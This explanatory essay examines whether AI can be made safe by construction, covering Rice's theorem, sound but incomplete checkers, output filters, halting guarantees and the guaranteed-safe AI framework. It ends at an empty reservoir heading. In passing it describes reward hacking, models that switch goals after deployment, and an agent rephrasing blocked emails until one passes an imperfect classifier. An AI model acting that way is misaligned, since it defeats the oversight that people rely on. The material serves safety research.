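# Can AI be made safe by construction, avoiding the limits of testing and inspection?

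## What testing, inspection and construction can each show

In computer science, verification means establishing that a program does what its makers intend and nothing they have ruled out. It matters for AI because companies now let AI systems run commands, write software and handle private data. An AI system is a program, usually a fairly short one that uses a very large table of learned numbers called weights.

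Engineers have three ways to gain confidence in such a system. They can test it by running it on some inputs and looking at the outputs, or inspect it by analysing its code or weights. Both are called post-hoc verification, because they start from a finished system. The third way is a construction-first approach, in which engineers build the system only from parts and operations that they have proved to preserve the property they want. The way they built the system then proves that it has the property. Some researchers think advanced AI needs this approach, because a theorem from the 1950s limits what post-hoc verification can ever achieve. The theorem does set a limit, but a narrower one than many accounts suggest, and much of the dispute over safe construction is about exactly where that limit lies.

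### One small program, seen three ways

*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a program that takes a picture and outputs a number for how likely the picture is to show a cat. The specification, a precise statement of what a system must or must not do, is that the number lies between 0 and 1, so that people can read it as a probability. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that the picture has only two pixels, with brightness *a* and *b* between 0 and 1, and that training produced the formula 0.7*a* + 0.5*b* − 0.1.

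A tester tries *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 0.5 and gets 0.5, then tries 0.2 and 0.8 and gets 0.44. Both results meet the specification. Only about one in 35 possible pictures breaks it, so someone who tries twenty at random has a better than even chance of seeing no failure. Strictly speaking, each run establishes something only about the picture tested.

Inspecting the formula works better than testing it. The score rises with each brightness value, so it is highest, at 1.1, when both are 1, and lowest, at −0.1, when both are 0. These two calculations cover every possible picture and reveal a fault at each end of the range. This works because the formula is simple enough to reason about, which is rarely true of a network with billions of weights.

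To guarantee the range by construction, the engineer adds a final operation, a clip, which replaces anything above 1 with 1 and anything below 0 with 0. The output then lies between 0 and 1 whatever formula comes before the clip, even if someone replaces that formula with an enormous neural network that nobody understands. This holds only if the part before the clip finishes running and produces an actual number. Ordinary computer arithmetic can also produce a special "not a number" value, which some clip functions let through. The guarantee also doesn't show that the program can recognize cats, since one that outputs 0.5 for every picture meets the specification.

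### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

The mathematical limit begins with the condition that the front part has to finish. The halting problem is to determine whether a given program, run on a given input, will eventually stop. No algorithm can do this correctly in every case. Computer scientists call such yes/no questions undecidable.

Suppose someone had written a perfect halting-checker. A programmer could then write a program that gives its own code to the checker and does the opposite of what the checker predicts. It loops forever if the answer is "stops", and stops if the answer is "loops forever". Either way the checker is wrong about this program, so no perfect checker exists. The name "halting problem" dates from the 1950s. *On Computable Numbers* (Turing, 1936) proved a closely related result that is even more relevant to safety. It showed that no machine can determine, from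 the description of an arbitrary machine, whether that machine ever prints a given symbol. If printing the symbol is replaced with sending a password, the result describes a present-day concern about AI agents.

Henry Gordon Rice generalised it in his 1951 doctoral dissertation. He proved that every non-trivial semantic property of programs is undecidable, a result now called Rice's theorem. A semantic property concerns what a program does, meaning its inputs and outputs, rather than how its code is written. It is non-trivial if some but not all programs have it. Examples are "always outputs a number between 0 and 1" and, if opening the safe counts among a program's outputs, "never opens the safe".

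Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, gives the proof in its most memorable form, crediting the construction to earlier work on whether anyone could contain a superintelligence. Suppose that a checker exists which reads any program at all and always returns the correct verdict, safe or unsafe. Take any program A and any input *w*, and write a new program P with two steps:

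1. Run A on *w*, showing nothing to the outside.
2. Open the safe.

If A halts on *w*, P reaches its second step and the safe opens. If A runs forever, P never reaches that step and the safe stays shut. P is therefore unsafe exactly when A halts on *w*, and checking whether P is safe also determines whether A halts on *w*. This holds for every A and *w*, so the checker would solve the halting problem. No algorithm can do that, and therefore the checker cannot exist.

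The same argument works for every other non-trivial semantic property. Let the silent program be one that runs forever and never does anything visible. Let B be any program such that exactly one of the two has the property, and let step 2 of P be "behave exactly like B". P then behaves like the silent program if A runs forever and like B if A halts, so deciding whether P has the property again decides whether A halts.

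Running a program for long enough will reveal any violation of a prohibition, such as opening the safe, but it can't show that no violation will ever occur. After a thousand uneventful steps, the program could still open the safe at step 1,001. Pérez-Acle illustrates this with a program that goes through the even numbers from 4 upward and opens the safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture, an open problem in mathematics, is that no such number exists. In a run of a million steps, the program checked every even number up to 2,000,004 without opening the safe, and mathematicians know of no counterexample below 4 × 10^18. Certifying the program as safe would still require a proof of the conjecture, even though its code is short and legible and hides nothing. Testing does work when the violation comes early enough. A companion program, which opens the safe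 if it finds a square of a million or more, did so at step 1,001.

### What the theorem leaves open

People often take Rice's theorem to prove more than it does. A forum post, *Rice’s Theorem says that AIs can’t determine much*, used it to argue that one AI agent could not reliably work out how another would decide by reading its source code. Replies gave the standard correction that the theorem rules out a single procedure that works for all programs, but not proofs about a particular program. For example, a program that does nothing but return 0 plainly halts.

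Turing had already noted as much in 1936. No general process can sort all machines into those that keep producing digits forever and those that get stuck, but he added in a footnote that whole classes of machines can often be shown to keep going. He also thought it possible that any given number of individual cases could be settled, though not by one uniform method, and that after enough of them the mathematician would need an essentially new idea to continue. *Safety and Soundness*, a chapter of a programming textbook from Brown University, notes that some programming languages guarantee that all their programs halt. Coq is one of them, as one of the forum replies points out. Computer scientists call a program that always halts total. A developer with one AI system to certify therefore faces the ordinary difficulty of finding a proof, rather than Rice's theorem as such. The proof may be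 easy to find, as with the clip, or as hard as a proof of Goldbach's conjecture.

The theorem also applies only to questions about a program's behaviour, not to questions about the form of its code. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) gives the example of whether a machine's description has at most 100 states, which anyone can check by counting. Safety depends on behaviour, but facts about form sometimes determine behaviour. If a language has exactly one instruction that opens the safe, a program whose text lacks this instruction will never open it. If the last operation in a program clips its output to a range, the output will never fall outside that range. Every construction-first guarantee works this way, by deriving a fact about a program's behaviour from a checkable fact about how someone put it together.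 The requirement on form is usually stricter than it needs to be, so some harmless programs fail it, such as one that contains the safe-opening instruction in a branch that never runs.

A checker is sound if it never approves a bad program, and complete if it approves every good one. Rice's theorem rules out a checker that always finishes and is both sound and complete, but it doesn't rule out one that may return "don't know". Such a checker approves a program only when it finds a proof, and it can be sound for every program. A checker that approves nothing is also sound, so a checker's practical value depends on how many good programs it approves. Gumbau Mezquita argues that for highly expressive systems, no verifier can be infallible, complete and practical to run all at once.

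Programmers live with this bargain every day. A type checker is a tool that sorts the values in a program into kinds, such as numbers and pairs of numbers, and rejects programs that might mix them up. *Ill-Typed Programs Don’t Evaluate*, a paper on type systems, mentions a one-line program that many of these tools reject:

`if true then 1 else (1, 1)`

The condition is always true, so the program always produces the number 1 and nothing can go wrong. But one branch yields a number and the other a pair. A typical type checker requires both branches to yield the same kind of value and doesn't work out which one will run, so it rejects this harmless program. A slightly more sophisticated checker could accept it, but no checker can classify every such program correctly, because a programmer can replace "true" with a condition that depends on whether some other program halts.

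The compiler for Rust, a programming language used in industry, checks how a program uses memory before the program can run. The Rust Book, an introduction to the language, calls this kind of analysis "inherently conservative", cites the halting problem as the reason some analysis is impossible, and accepts that the compiler might reject a correct program. *The Usability of Ownership* (Crichton, 2020) explains that an error message may mean either that the code is faulty or that the analysis is too weak to recognize that the code is correct, and that newcomers have trouble telling which.

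The share of programs that sound methods can certify depends heavily on the property. Pérez-Acle examined all 483,641 valid programs of up to four instructions in a small artificial language. Sound methods certified 98.2% of them with respect to opening the safe, and were never wrong. For confidentiality, which requires a program to publish the same thing whichever of two secrets it holds, they certified only 42.6% of the programs whose true status was known. The share can also fall as machines get larger. Among complete models of tiny machines, the crude rule "no safe-opening instruction anywhere" let through 71.9% of the safe machines with three states and 47.3% of those with five.

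Any sound checker will fail to approve some safe programs. For any such checker, a programmer can write a program that does something unsafe if the checker approves it and otherwise does nothing. A sound checker can never approve this program, so the program does nothing and is therefore safe. This particular program is useless, and Pérez-Acle's simulations suggest that such cases are rare unless someone looks for them. Leaving aside programs whose status remained unresolved, running each of 2.2 million random programs for 128 steps was enough to catch every unsafe one. Pérez-Acle concludes that the obstruction is "adversarial rather than typical". But a trained AI system is not a random string of instructions, nor is it usually written to defeat its checker, so these figures are a weak guide to how often the limit would matter for AI.

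### Why finite computers do not rescue exhaustive checking

The halting problem assumes unlimited memory and time, which no real computer has. A machine with *m* bits of memory has 2^*m* possible states. If a deterministic program runs without outside input and has not opened the safe within 2^*m* steps, it has returned to an earlier state and will repeat the same loop forever, so its safety is decidable. Similarly, if a program always halts and its input has a fixed length, a tester could run it on every possible input. Melo and colleagues describe this check as "decidable, though intractable".

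Testing every possible input is intractable even when the inputs are small. An input of 100 bits, about a dozen characters of text, can take 2^100 values, or about 1.3 × 10^30. At a billion tests a second, trying them all would take about 4 × 10^13 years, roughly three thousand times the age of the universe. Each further bit doubles the time, and a black-and-white photograph of 100 by 100 pixels, at eight bits a pixel, has 80,000 bits.

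Analysis can sometimes avoid going through the cases one at a time, as it did with the two-pixel formula, but Pérez-Acle proves that it cannot always do so. The proof adds a time limit to the contrary program from the halting problem. The program runs the checker on its own code and does the opposite of the verdict before time runs out. Any checker that finishes well within the limit is wrong about this program, so a checker that is right about every program must, on some of them, spend essentially as long as it would take to run them. In a demonstration with eight checkers, each facing a program written against it, only the one that simulated the program for the whole time limit gave correct verdicts. A checker that simulated the program for half the limit was wrong at every limit tried, from 8 steps to 1,024.

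Neural networks are more restricted than programs in general, but in the worst case they are still very hard to verify. Großmann (2026) collects the known results in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*. For networks made of ReLU units, which pass on a positive number unchanged and turn a negative one into zero, verifying even simple properties is NP-complete, which means that nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) shows that this is true even when every layer of the network is only four units wide. For one idealised kind of transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, the problem is EXPSPACE-complete, which means that the memory a verifier needs can grow exponentially with the size of the problem. Großmann adds that these are worst-case results and do not make every network or every property hard to verify. They do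 leave no realistic hope of a single procedure that efficiently verifies any network a company trains. People have to find out by trying whether a particular trained network is manageable.

### Whether the stated goal is the right one

In the examples so far, the wanted property was given, such as keeping the safe shut or staying between 0 and 1. For an AI system, someone has to specify it. This divides alignment, the problem of getting a system to do what people intend, into two parts. Outer alignment concerns whether the stated goal is right, and inner alignment concerns whether the system pursues that goal.

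Melo and colleagues illustrate failures of outer alignment with a game-playing agent. Its designers want it to finish the game but reward it for points, and it finds a way to keep collecting points without ever finishing, which satisfies the stated goal. Inner alignment can fail even when the stated goal is perfect. Großmann describes a known form of this failure, goal misgeneralization, in which a model behaves competently in a new setting but pursues the wrong goal. Melo and colleagues worry in particular about large models that pursue the intended objective during training but switch to another once in use. Tests run during development would probably miss this kind of fault.

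Rice's theorem bears on the inner question. Melo and colleagues apply it using a judge function, a program that takes an input and an output and returns true if the output is acceptable and false if not. Given such a function, no algorithm can determine for an arbitrary AI system whether all its outputs will pass. Neither the theorem nor any proof that takes the judge function as given shows whether the function captures what anyone wants. The clipped cat-scorer, for example, is certainly inner-aligned with the rule "between 0 and 1", but that rule is a poor statement of what its owner wants.

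The inner result concerns arbitrary systems, so Melo and colleagues conclude that developers should stop trying to certify them and instead build from operations with proved properties. Rice's theorem allows this. A developer who accepts only programs of a certain form is in effect using a sound and incomplete checker, as Rust programmers do, and never has to handle the programs on which a general checker would fail. But every such scheme rejects some safe programs, which might include the useful ones, and someone still has to write the judge function. It is therefore unclear whether restricting what developers build removes the limit or only moves it elsewhere.

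## The case that construction avoids the undecidability limit

To avoid the limit set by Rice's theorem, Melo and colleagues propose that a developer start with a finite set of base models that provably have the desired property and a finite set of operations that provably preserve it. Every system the developer releases must come from applying those operations to those models a finite number of times. Melo and colleagues call the base models and operations axioms, and they present the idea as support for Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, who want advanced AI to come with proofs of safety.

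### Induction over the parts

The property in this example is the same as for the cat-scorer, that the output lies between 0 and 1 for every input. Suppose the kit contains three base models that read a two-pixel picture. One returns the brightness *a*, another returns the brightness *b*, and the third always returns 0. All three have the property. The only operation is averaging, which turns two functions *f* and *g* into (*f* + *g*)/2. If *f* and *g* both lie between 0 and 1, their sum lies between 0 and 2, so their average lies between 0 and 1.

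The rest of the proof is by induction. The base models, which are built in zero steps, have the property. If every system built in at most *k* steps has it, so does every system built in *k* + 1 steps, because each is the average of two systems that have it. The proof therefore applies to every system the kit can produce, although there are infinitely many and some have formulas millions of terms long. To check one, an inspector reads the record of how the developer built it and confirms that every step uses a permitted part. The time this takes is proportional to the length of the record, however hard the finished formula would be to analyse.

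Adding two functions can break the bound. If *a* and *b* are both 0.8, their sum is 1.6, so a kit that includes addition can't guarantee the bound. Multiplying two functions preserves it, and so does replacing *f* with 1 − *f*. The developer can add both operations to the kit after one small proof for each, without redoing the proof for averaging.

Neural networks constantly add numbers, so this toy kit is far from practical. Melo and colleagues use a different property, halting, as their main example. Each layer of an ordinary network performs a fixed amount of arithmetic, so a network with finitely many layers finishes on every input, whatever its weights. This is a real guarantee about systems nobody understands, but halting is a modest requirement.

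Even the toy kit leaves out some safe systems. The function 0.7*a* + 0.3*b* never leaves the range, but the kit can't build it exactly, because repeated averaging only produces weights that are fractions whose denominator is a power of two, such as 3/4. The loss hardly matters in this case, because the developer can get as close to 0.7 as anyone likes, for example with 717/1024, which is about 0.7002.

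### Filtering the outputs of an arbitrary model

The second device of Melo and colleagues works with a model from outside the kit. The system runs the model on an input and passes the input and output to the judge function. If the judge function returns true, the system releases the output. Otherwise, it releases a default output that the judge function accepts. The judge function therefore accepts every output the system releases, whatever the model does. The clip on the cat-scorer is a simple filter of the same kind.

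Rice's theorem is not an obstacle, because the system only has to evaluate each output as it comes, not determine whether the model would ever produce a bad one. But this approach has three requirements.

The model has to halt, or there may never be an output to evaluate.

The judge function must also be a program that always halts, a condition that is easy to overlook when the outputs are themselves programs, as a coding assistant's are. By Rice's theorem, no such judge function can accept exactly the code that never opens the safe. A developer would have to settle for one that is sound but incomplete, meaning that it rejects all code that could open the safe but also some code that never would.

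Finally, every input needs at least one acceptable output, and the system has to be able to find one. A fixed refusal may be enough for a chatbot. A car controller at motorway speed has no single command that is acceptable in every situation, and doing nothing is sometimes the worst choice. The system could search all possible outputs until the judge function accepts one, but that may take too long for a moving car.

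The filter also adds computation, because the judge function has to run every time, and each default output replaces an answer that someone might have wanted. If all of a model's outputs fail, the filtered system is safe but only issues refusals. Melo and colleagues point out that a developer could use the same technique with a malicious judge function to build a provably misaligned system. They consider Constitutional Classifiers, which are trained filters that block harmful outputs of language models, the closest thing in current practice. With such a filter the theorem still holds, but it only establishes that everything released has passed the classifier.

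### What happens when the model runs in a loop

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Each token takes a fixed amount of computation, and the software runs the model in a loop until it produces a token that marks the end. Nothing guarantees that it ever will, so developers impose a maximum length. An AI agent adds a second loop, in which the model proposes an action, software carries it out, and the result becomes part of the next input. Melo and colleagues accept that this second loop breaks their guarantee, because the agent may never finish and a judge function defined for one output of the model does not cover a whole run. Some reasoning models are designed in ways that add to the problem. One method that Melo and colleagues cite suppresses the token that would end the model's reasoning and inserts the word "Wait" so that the model continues.

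Running a language model in a loop greatly increases what it can compute. *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, 2023) showed that a deterministic language model that reads inputs of limited length is equivalent to a machine with a finite number of states. Schuurmans connected an existing model, Flan-U-PaLM 540B, to an external memory that it could read and write. With suitable prompts and no change to the model's weights, the combination could simulate a universal Turing machine, which can run any program. *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024) removed the need for external memory by letting a model generate text without limit, using a system of 2,027 rules. Each step of such a loop halts, but whether the loop itself ever halts, or ever does some particular thing, is as undecidable as it is for programs in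 general.

The simplest remedy is a step counter that stops the agent after a fixed number of rounds. Melo and colleagues also describe a version inside the model, where a hidden parameter forces the output into a final state after enough iterations, and no later input can move it out. They suggest limiting the final states to about 32 so that human specialists can examine each one. A counter guarantees halting because it goes down by one each round and can't go below zero, but it doesn't guarantee that the agent stops at a good point. An agent that runs out of steps halfway through moving a company's files may leave them in a worse state than before it started, so the developer has to make sure that stopping is acceptable wherever the counter could run out.

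Their other remedy is to charge the agent for time. They define its utility as

U(*t*, *s*) = R(*s*) − C(*t*),

where R(*s*) is the reward for reaching state *s* and C(*t*) is a cost that rises with running time *t*. After some time T, the cost must exceed every possible reward. Suppose that the largest reward is 100 and the cost is e^(0.1*t*). Finishing the task at step 30 is then worth about 80, and finishing it at step 60 is worth about −303. From step 47 onwards, no reward can cover the cost.

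This gives an agent that maximizes U a reason to stop, provided that stopping also stops the cost from rising. Melo and colleagues describe the formula as "mathematically guaranteeing eventual halting", which is too strong. The formula can guarantee halting only if the system actually maximizes U, and whether a trained system does so is the inner alignment problem that the construction was supposed to solve. The formula also needs a ceiling on rewards, because if they can grow as fast as the exponential cost, the agent may never reach a point where stopping increases its utility. An earlier version of the work, *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024), explicitly requires a penalty larger than the highest reward the model could ever receive. The counter doesn't depend on what the system maximizes or on a reward ceiling, and the time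 cost is better seen as a way to encourage the agent to finish before the counter runs out.

### What halting does and does not settle

Melo and colleagues write that once halting is decidable for a system, its other non-trivial properties, including alignment, become decidable too. This is true if the inputs have a fixed length, because a tester could in principle run them all, but it is false if the inputs can be any length. For example, given any program M, we can write a program *f* that takes a number *n*, runs M for *n* steps, and outputs 1 if M has halted by then and 0 if it hasn't. This program always halts, but it outputs 1 for some *n* if and only if M halts. A method that could tell, for every such program, whether it ever outputs 1 would therefore solve the halting problem.

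Matos (2016), in *Primitive recursive functions versus partial recursive functions*, used essentially this construction to work out which questions about programs become easier when the programs always halt. The primitive recursive functions are a large class of functions computable with only loops whose number of repetitions is fixed before the loop begins, so the programs always halt. Some questions that are undecidable in general become decidable for these programs. For example, running the program settles whether it outputs 0 on input 0. Whether the program ever outputs 0 remains exactly as undecidable as before. Whether it outputs 0 on every input is still undecidable but becomes easier, because a tester who keeps trying inputs will eventually find any exception, whereas a program that might not halt can also fail by running forever, which the tester cannot confirm by waiting.

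Reading a program's code adds less to testing than one might expect. Consider any class of always-halting programs that a machine can list one after another. In *A Rice-like theorem for primitive recursive functions*, Hoyrup (2015) proved that if a general procedure can confirm some property of behaviour by reading a program from the class, another procedure can confirm it by running the program, given an upper bound on the program's size. The second procedure lists every program in the class up to that size. It discards those whose outputs differ from what it observes, and meanwhile applies the code-reading procedure to all of them. Once every program on the list has been discarded or confirmed, the program under test must behave like one of the confirmed ones, so it has the property. This method would be hopelessly slow in practice.

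The same pattern appears in transformers. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) studies models that read a whole text and return a single result, as a spam filter does. These models finish on every text, but for an idealised class of them, it is undecidable whether a given model accepts any text at all. The question becomes decidable if the text has a maximum length, or if the model uses a fixed number of bits per number, as real hardware does. It is still very hard to answer. With a length limit, the problem is at least NP-complete, and with fixed-width arithmetic, the time needed can grow exponentially in the worst cases. Melo and colleagues recommend keeping the problem to something like 2^80 possibilities rather than 2^1,000,000, but even 2^80 would take about 38 million years to check at a billion per second.

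So halting does little for someone who wants to verify a finished system, but it does much more for the filter. Suppose a filter replaces every 1 that the program *f* outputs with 0. The filtered program is then certain never to output 1 for any M, including those whose halting no one can determine. But it always outputs 0, so if M does halt, the filter has removed the only informative answers *f* could give.

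Melo and colleagues write that decidability "is not a solution for the alignment problem" and describe it as a starting point for future work. They assume throughout that someone has already written the judge function, and they call this the filter's main practical difficulty.

### Harm spread over many steps

A judge function that looks at one output at a time can approve every step of a harmful sequence. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, gives the example of an assistant that makes payments under a rule that the total paid to any recipient in a day must stay below a cap. If the cap is $1,000, three $400 payments to the same recipient in one day break the rule, even though each is acceptable on its own. To catch the third payment, the judge function needs a running total for each recipient and day. Melo and colleagues allow their judge function to take context as well as the current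 input, so they could include this total, but they don't work out how.

With the history included, the induction can run over time instead of over the parts of a model. The total starts at zero, and the filter releases a payment only if the new total stays within the cap, so the total is within the cap after every step. This requires each step and the judge function to halt, but not the agent as a whole, so prohibitions of this sort can be guaranteed without a halting constraint on the whole agent.

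Ray proved exactly which rules a filter of this kind can enforce, assuming that it must act before an irreversible action and must never interfere with an agent that is obeying the rule. They are the prohibitions whose every violation occurs at a definite point that the filter can recognize from the history so far. The filter can't enforce the rule "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation", because if it lets the payment through, the confirmation may never come, and if it blocks the payment, it may have disrupted an agent that was about to confirm. Software that could hold the payment back until the confirmation arrived could enforce the rule, but many actions can't be delayed in this way.

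Imperfect judge functions are a further problem. A filter can use arithmetic to check whether a payment exceeds a cap, but no exact test exists for whether an email contains personal information, so for that it has to rely on a classifier that sometimes errs. Ray also shows that error rates measured on an unfiltered agent may not carry over to a filtered one, because blocking an action changes what the agent tries next. A perfect judge function would catch every violation however the agent responded, but an agent that keeps rephrasing a blocked email may eventually find a version that gets past an imperfect one.

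### What every kit leaves out

The kit for averages could not produce 0.7*a* + 0.3*b*. Any kit for always-halting programs also leaves some out if its programs accept inputs of any size, and no improvement to the kit will let it produce them all. *Church's Thesis and Functional Programming* (Turner, 2006) gives a one-line proof by a diagonal argument.

A kit with finitely many parts and operations produces programs that a machine can list: program 0, program 1, program 2 and so on. Suppose that each takes a whole number and returns a whole number, and that the list begins like this:

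| | Input 0 | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program 0 (always 0) | **0** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Program 1 (*n*) | 0 | **1** | 2 | 3 |
| Program 2 (*n*²) | 0 | 1 | **4** | 9 |
| Program 3 (2^*n*) | 1 | 2 | 4 | **8** |

The developer can write a new program that, given *n*, finds program *n* on the list, runs it on the input *n* and adds 1 to the result. Its outputs begin 1, 2, 5, 9. The new program always halts, because every program on the list does. But it differs from program 0 on input 0, from program 1 on input 1, and so on down the list, so the kit can't produce it. The developer can add it to the kit as a new part, but the same method then gives an always-halting program that the larger kit can't produce.

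The missing program can also be a safe one. Suppose the kit is for programs with outputs between 0 and 1. Instead of adding 1, let the new program output 0 if program *n* gives more than a half on input *n*, and 1 otherwise. Its outputs stay in the range, and it still differs from every program on the list. The same method works for any judge function that accepts at least two outputs for each input and gives the developer a way to find them. If inputs have a fixed length, the argument doesn't apply to a kit that includes every possible lookup table, but for 100-bit inputs each table would need 2^100 rows.

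Pérez-Acle proved that any sound set of rules for certifying safe programs fails to certify some safe program of about the same length in bits as the rules, so the gaps are not limited to enormous programs.

One useful program is missing from any language in which every program halts. Turner (1995), in *Elementary Strong Functional Programming*, points out that such a language can't express its own interpreter, a program that takes the text of any program in the language and runs it. If it could, a programmer could use the interpreter to run program *n* on input *n* and add 1, which would put the diagonal program in the language. This matters for AI agents that write and run code. An agent written in such a language could not run every program the language can express unless it limited how long each one could run. Turner notes that programmers can write the interpreter in a slightly stronger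 language that also guarantees halting, and that they can still write a compiler, which translates programs without running them, in the original language.

### Whether programmers would miss it

Turner thought the loss worth accepting. The 1995 paper proposed a style of programming in which every program halts by construction, which Turner later named in *Total Functional Programming*. A functional program is a set of equations that define functions, for instance the factorial, the product of all whole numbers up to *n*:

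fac(0) = 1
fac(*n* + 1) = (*n* + 1) × fac(*n*)

The second equation defines fac in terms of itself, but it doesn't loop forever because each call uses a smaller number until it reaches 0. Turner's main rule is that a function may call itself only on a piece of its input. Built-in operations must also always return an answer, so 0 divided by 0 becomes 0. A compiler can check these rules from the text of a program, just as an inspector can check the record of a system built by averaging.

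Such a language can still express every function that mathematicians can prove, from the ordinary axioms of arithmetic, will always halt, a result Turner credits to Kurt Gödel. Turner estimated from examples, rather than a survey, that about 80% of the algorithms programmers ordinarily write already follow the rules. Many of the rest can be rewritten without losing speed, and Turner conjectured that all of them can. For example, the sorting method quicksort breaks the main rule, but another method, treesort, obeys it and makes exactly the same comparisons. Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers was hard to express naturally. As a last resort, a programmer who can calculate an upper limit on the number of steps can pass that number to the function and have it count down.

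An operating system can keep its guarantee even though it is meant to run indefinitely. Turner treated it as a function that turns an endless stream of requests into an endless stream of responses, and required each response to arrive in finite time. An agent whose filter checks every action against the history has the same structure, so it can also run indefinitely without losing its guarantee.

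McBride, in *Turing-Completeness Totally Free*, argues that programmers give up little by using a language that guarantees halting. Such a language can still describe any computation, including one that never ends, as a finite set of instructions for taking the next step. A separate function then runs the description on a limited supply of "petrol", using one unit for each recursive call, and returns either the answer or a report that the supply has run out. The user can add more petrol and try again. The language does not guarantee that an answer will come, but no language could guarantee that for every computation.

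McBride's device is another form of the step counter of Melo and colleagues. A developer can easily add a counter to any program, including one that does harm on its first step, so a kit that guarantees halting excludes very little harmful behaviour. Turner's evidence that programmers can work comfortably inside such a kit concerns only halting. No one knows of a similar addition that would make an arbitrary program meet a requirement such as never misleading the user and leave its useful behaviour intact. The filter is the nearest substitute, and it can be no better than the judge function that someone has to write for it.

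## The case for proofs about AI acting in a modelled world

A judge function accepts or rejects an output, but people usually care about the output's consequences. A command to open a valve may be harmless or disastrous, depending on how much water is behind the valve and where it will go. A developer who wants to prove something about consequences therefore needs a world model, a mathematical description of the system's surroundings. Several well-known AI researchers want the safety of advanced AI to rest on proofs of this kind. Their argument is more about adversaries than about Rice's theorem.

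### Why adversaries make proof attractive

In *Provably Safe Systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue that only mathematical proof can guarantee human control of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. They expect every AGI to be able to hack as well as the best human hackers, and want designs that would withstand such an attacker.

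Testing does badly by this standard. If one input in a trillion makes a system fail, random tests will almost certainly miss it, and it might never come up in ordinary use. But an attacker who finds that input can use it every time. A proof covers all inputs, so an attacker can succeed only by going outside the terms of the proof. Greater intelligence doesn't change this, because even a more capable system "cannot prove a mathematical falsehood".

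Tegmark and Omohundro also claim, less convincingly, that where no proof of safety exists, malicious AGIs will very likely find and exploit vulnerabilities. Any sound checker leaves some safe programs unapproved, so a missing proof is not evidence of a flaw. But without a proof, a defender can't tell a safe system from one with an undiscovered flaw, which may be reason enough to want a proof.

The plan depends on proofs being much easier to check than to find. Showing that 8,051 is not a prime number may require trying many divisors, but once someone has found 83 × 97, anyone can confirm the answer with one multiplication, without trusting the person who found it. Formal proofs are similar. Each step has to follow from earlier steps by a fixed rule, so a small program can check a proof that took an enormous search to find, and an untrusted AI can do the searching. As early evidence, Tegmark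 and Omohundro cite an OpenAI system that proved 56.5% of the theorems in the MetaMath library in 2020, and one from Meta that proved 82.6% in 2022. They expected AI to be able to supply the proofs they needed before long, and finding proofs has since come to take much less effort.

They would use these proofs in two ways. One is proof-carrying code, which George Necula proposed in 1998. A program comes with a proof that it meets a given specification, and the computer checks the proof before running the program. The other is what they call a provable contract, which is secure hardware that checks whether an action complies with a rule before a device carries it out. They apply both to a scenario in which terrorists use AI to design a virus, pay a laboratory to make the DNA and spread the virus with drones. Under their scheme, the design software, the DNA synthesiser and the drones would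 each require a proof of safety before operating, so the plan could fail at any of the three.

People would still write the specifications, with help from AI. Tegmark and Omohundro expect that most powerful systems in use would not be neural networks, because their inner workings look too messy to verify. Neural networks would discover useful algorithms, and AI would turn these into ordinary code with a proof attached. They also allow for an AI that remains inscrutable but has to supply a safety proof with every action it recommends. This requirement is far more modest because the proof concerns the action, not the AI.

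### A world model, a specification and a verifier

Dalrymple, Skalse and fifteen colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Tegmark and Omohundro, put these ideas into a general framework in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). They call an AI system guaranteed safe if it comes with a quantitative safety guarantee that rests on three components. The world model describes how the AI affects its surroundings. The specification states which effects are acceptable. The verifier shows that the system meets the specification relative to the world model, ideally by producing a proof certificate, a proof that a small, simple program can check.

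Under the definition, the world model must also cover every future effect that matters to the specification. Where the model can't be exact, it should if possible allow for more outcomes than could really happen. The specification should also express how much risk society accepts, preferably after collective deliberation.

Dalrymple and colleagues compare AI with bridge-building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade. A deeper theory of structures later brought failures below 0.4% per decade. AI developers still rely mainly on trial and error. Testers examined ChatGPT for several months, but users got round its safety measures within a day of its release.

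Each component comes in numbered grades, according to how much safety it would provide if it worked:

| Component | Lowest grades | Middle grades | Highest grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | None, or a trained simulator that nobody can inspect | Models of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited | Models with a proof that they soundly simplify the laws of physics; above these, no model, because the specification holds in every possible world |
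| Specification (0–7) | None, or the intuitions of human judges | Hand-written rules for limited properties; logical rules that use neural networks to recognise some concepts | Everything that people might want, in every context |
| Verifier (0–10) | None, or improvised tests | Automated searches for failures, some of which would cover every input if they ran forever | A proved limit on the probability of failure, with a proof short enough for people to read |

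A proof is best when it needs no world model, and some guarantees can be proved without one. The clip keeps the cat-scorer's output between 0 and 1 whatever the world is like. Guarantees about floods, money or injuries do need a world model, because an action's effect on them depends on facts outside the program.

A single system can combine models of different grades, such as strict physical models of its sensors and looser models of the people around it. Nobody can predict human behaviour precisely, so Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the world model could specify a range of things each person might do, without probabilities, and that the verifier should check that the specification holds for all of them. The guarantee then doesn't depend on predicting anyone correctly, as long as the range includes what people actually do.

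"Guaranteed" covers more than proof here. Dalrymple and colleagues write that strong guarantees need a verifier of grade 8 or above, which at least establishes how much of the system's possible behaviour it has not yet covered. But their definition also includes estimates that only approach the right answer as the amount of computation grows. Such an estimate could still be badly wrong when the computation stops, so two systems that both qualify as guaranteed safe may deserve very different amounts of trust.

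The applications that Dalrymple and colleagues describe also vary widely in how precisely they are specified. One is translating programs from C into Rust, where the new program must do the same as the old one and lack certain kinds of security flaw. A logician could almost write this requirement down, although they note that even this can get complicated. The specification for a medical agent, that it diagnose diseases precisely relative to a model of the human body, is still an aspiration.

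### A reservoir with an untrusted controller

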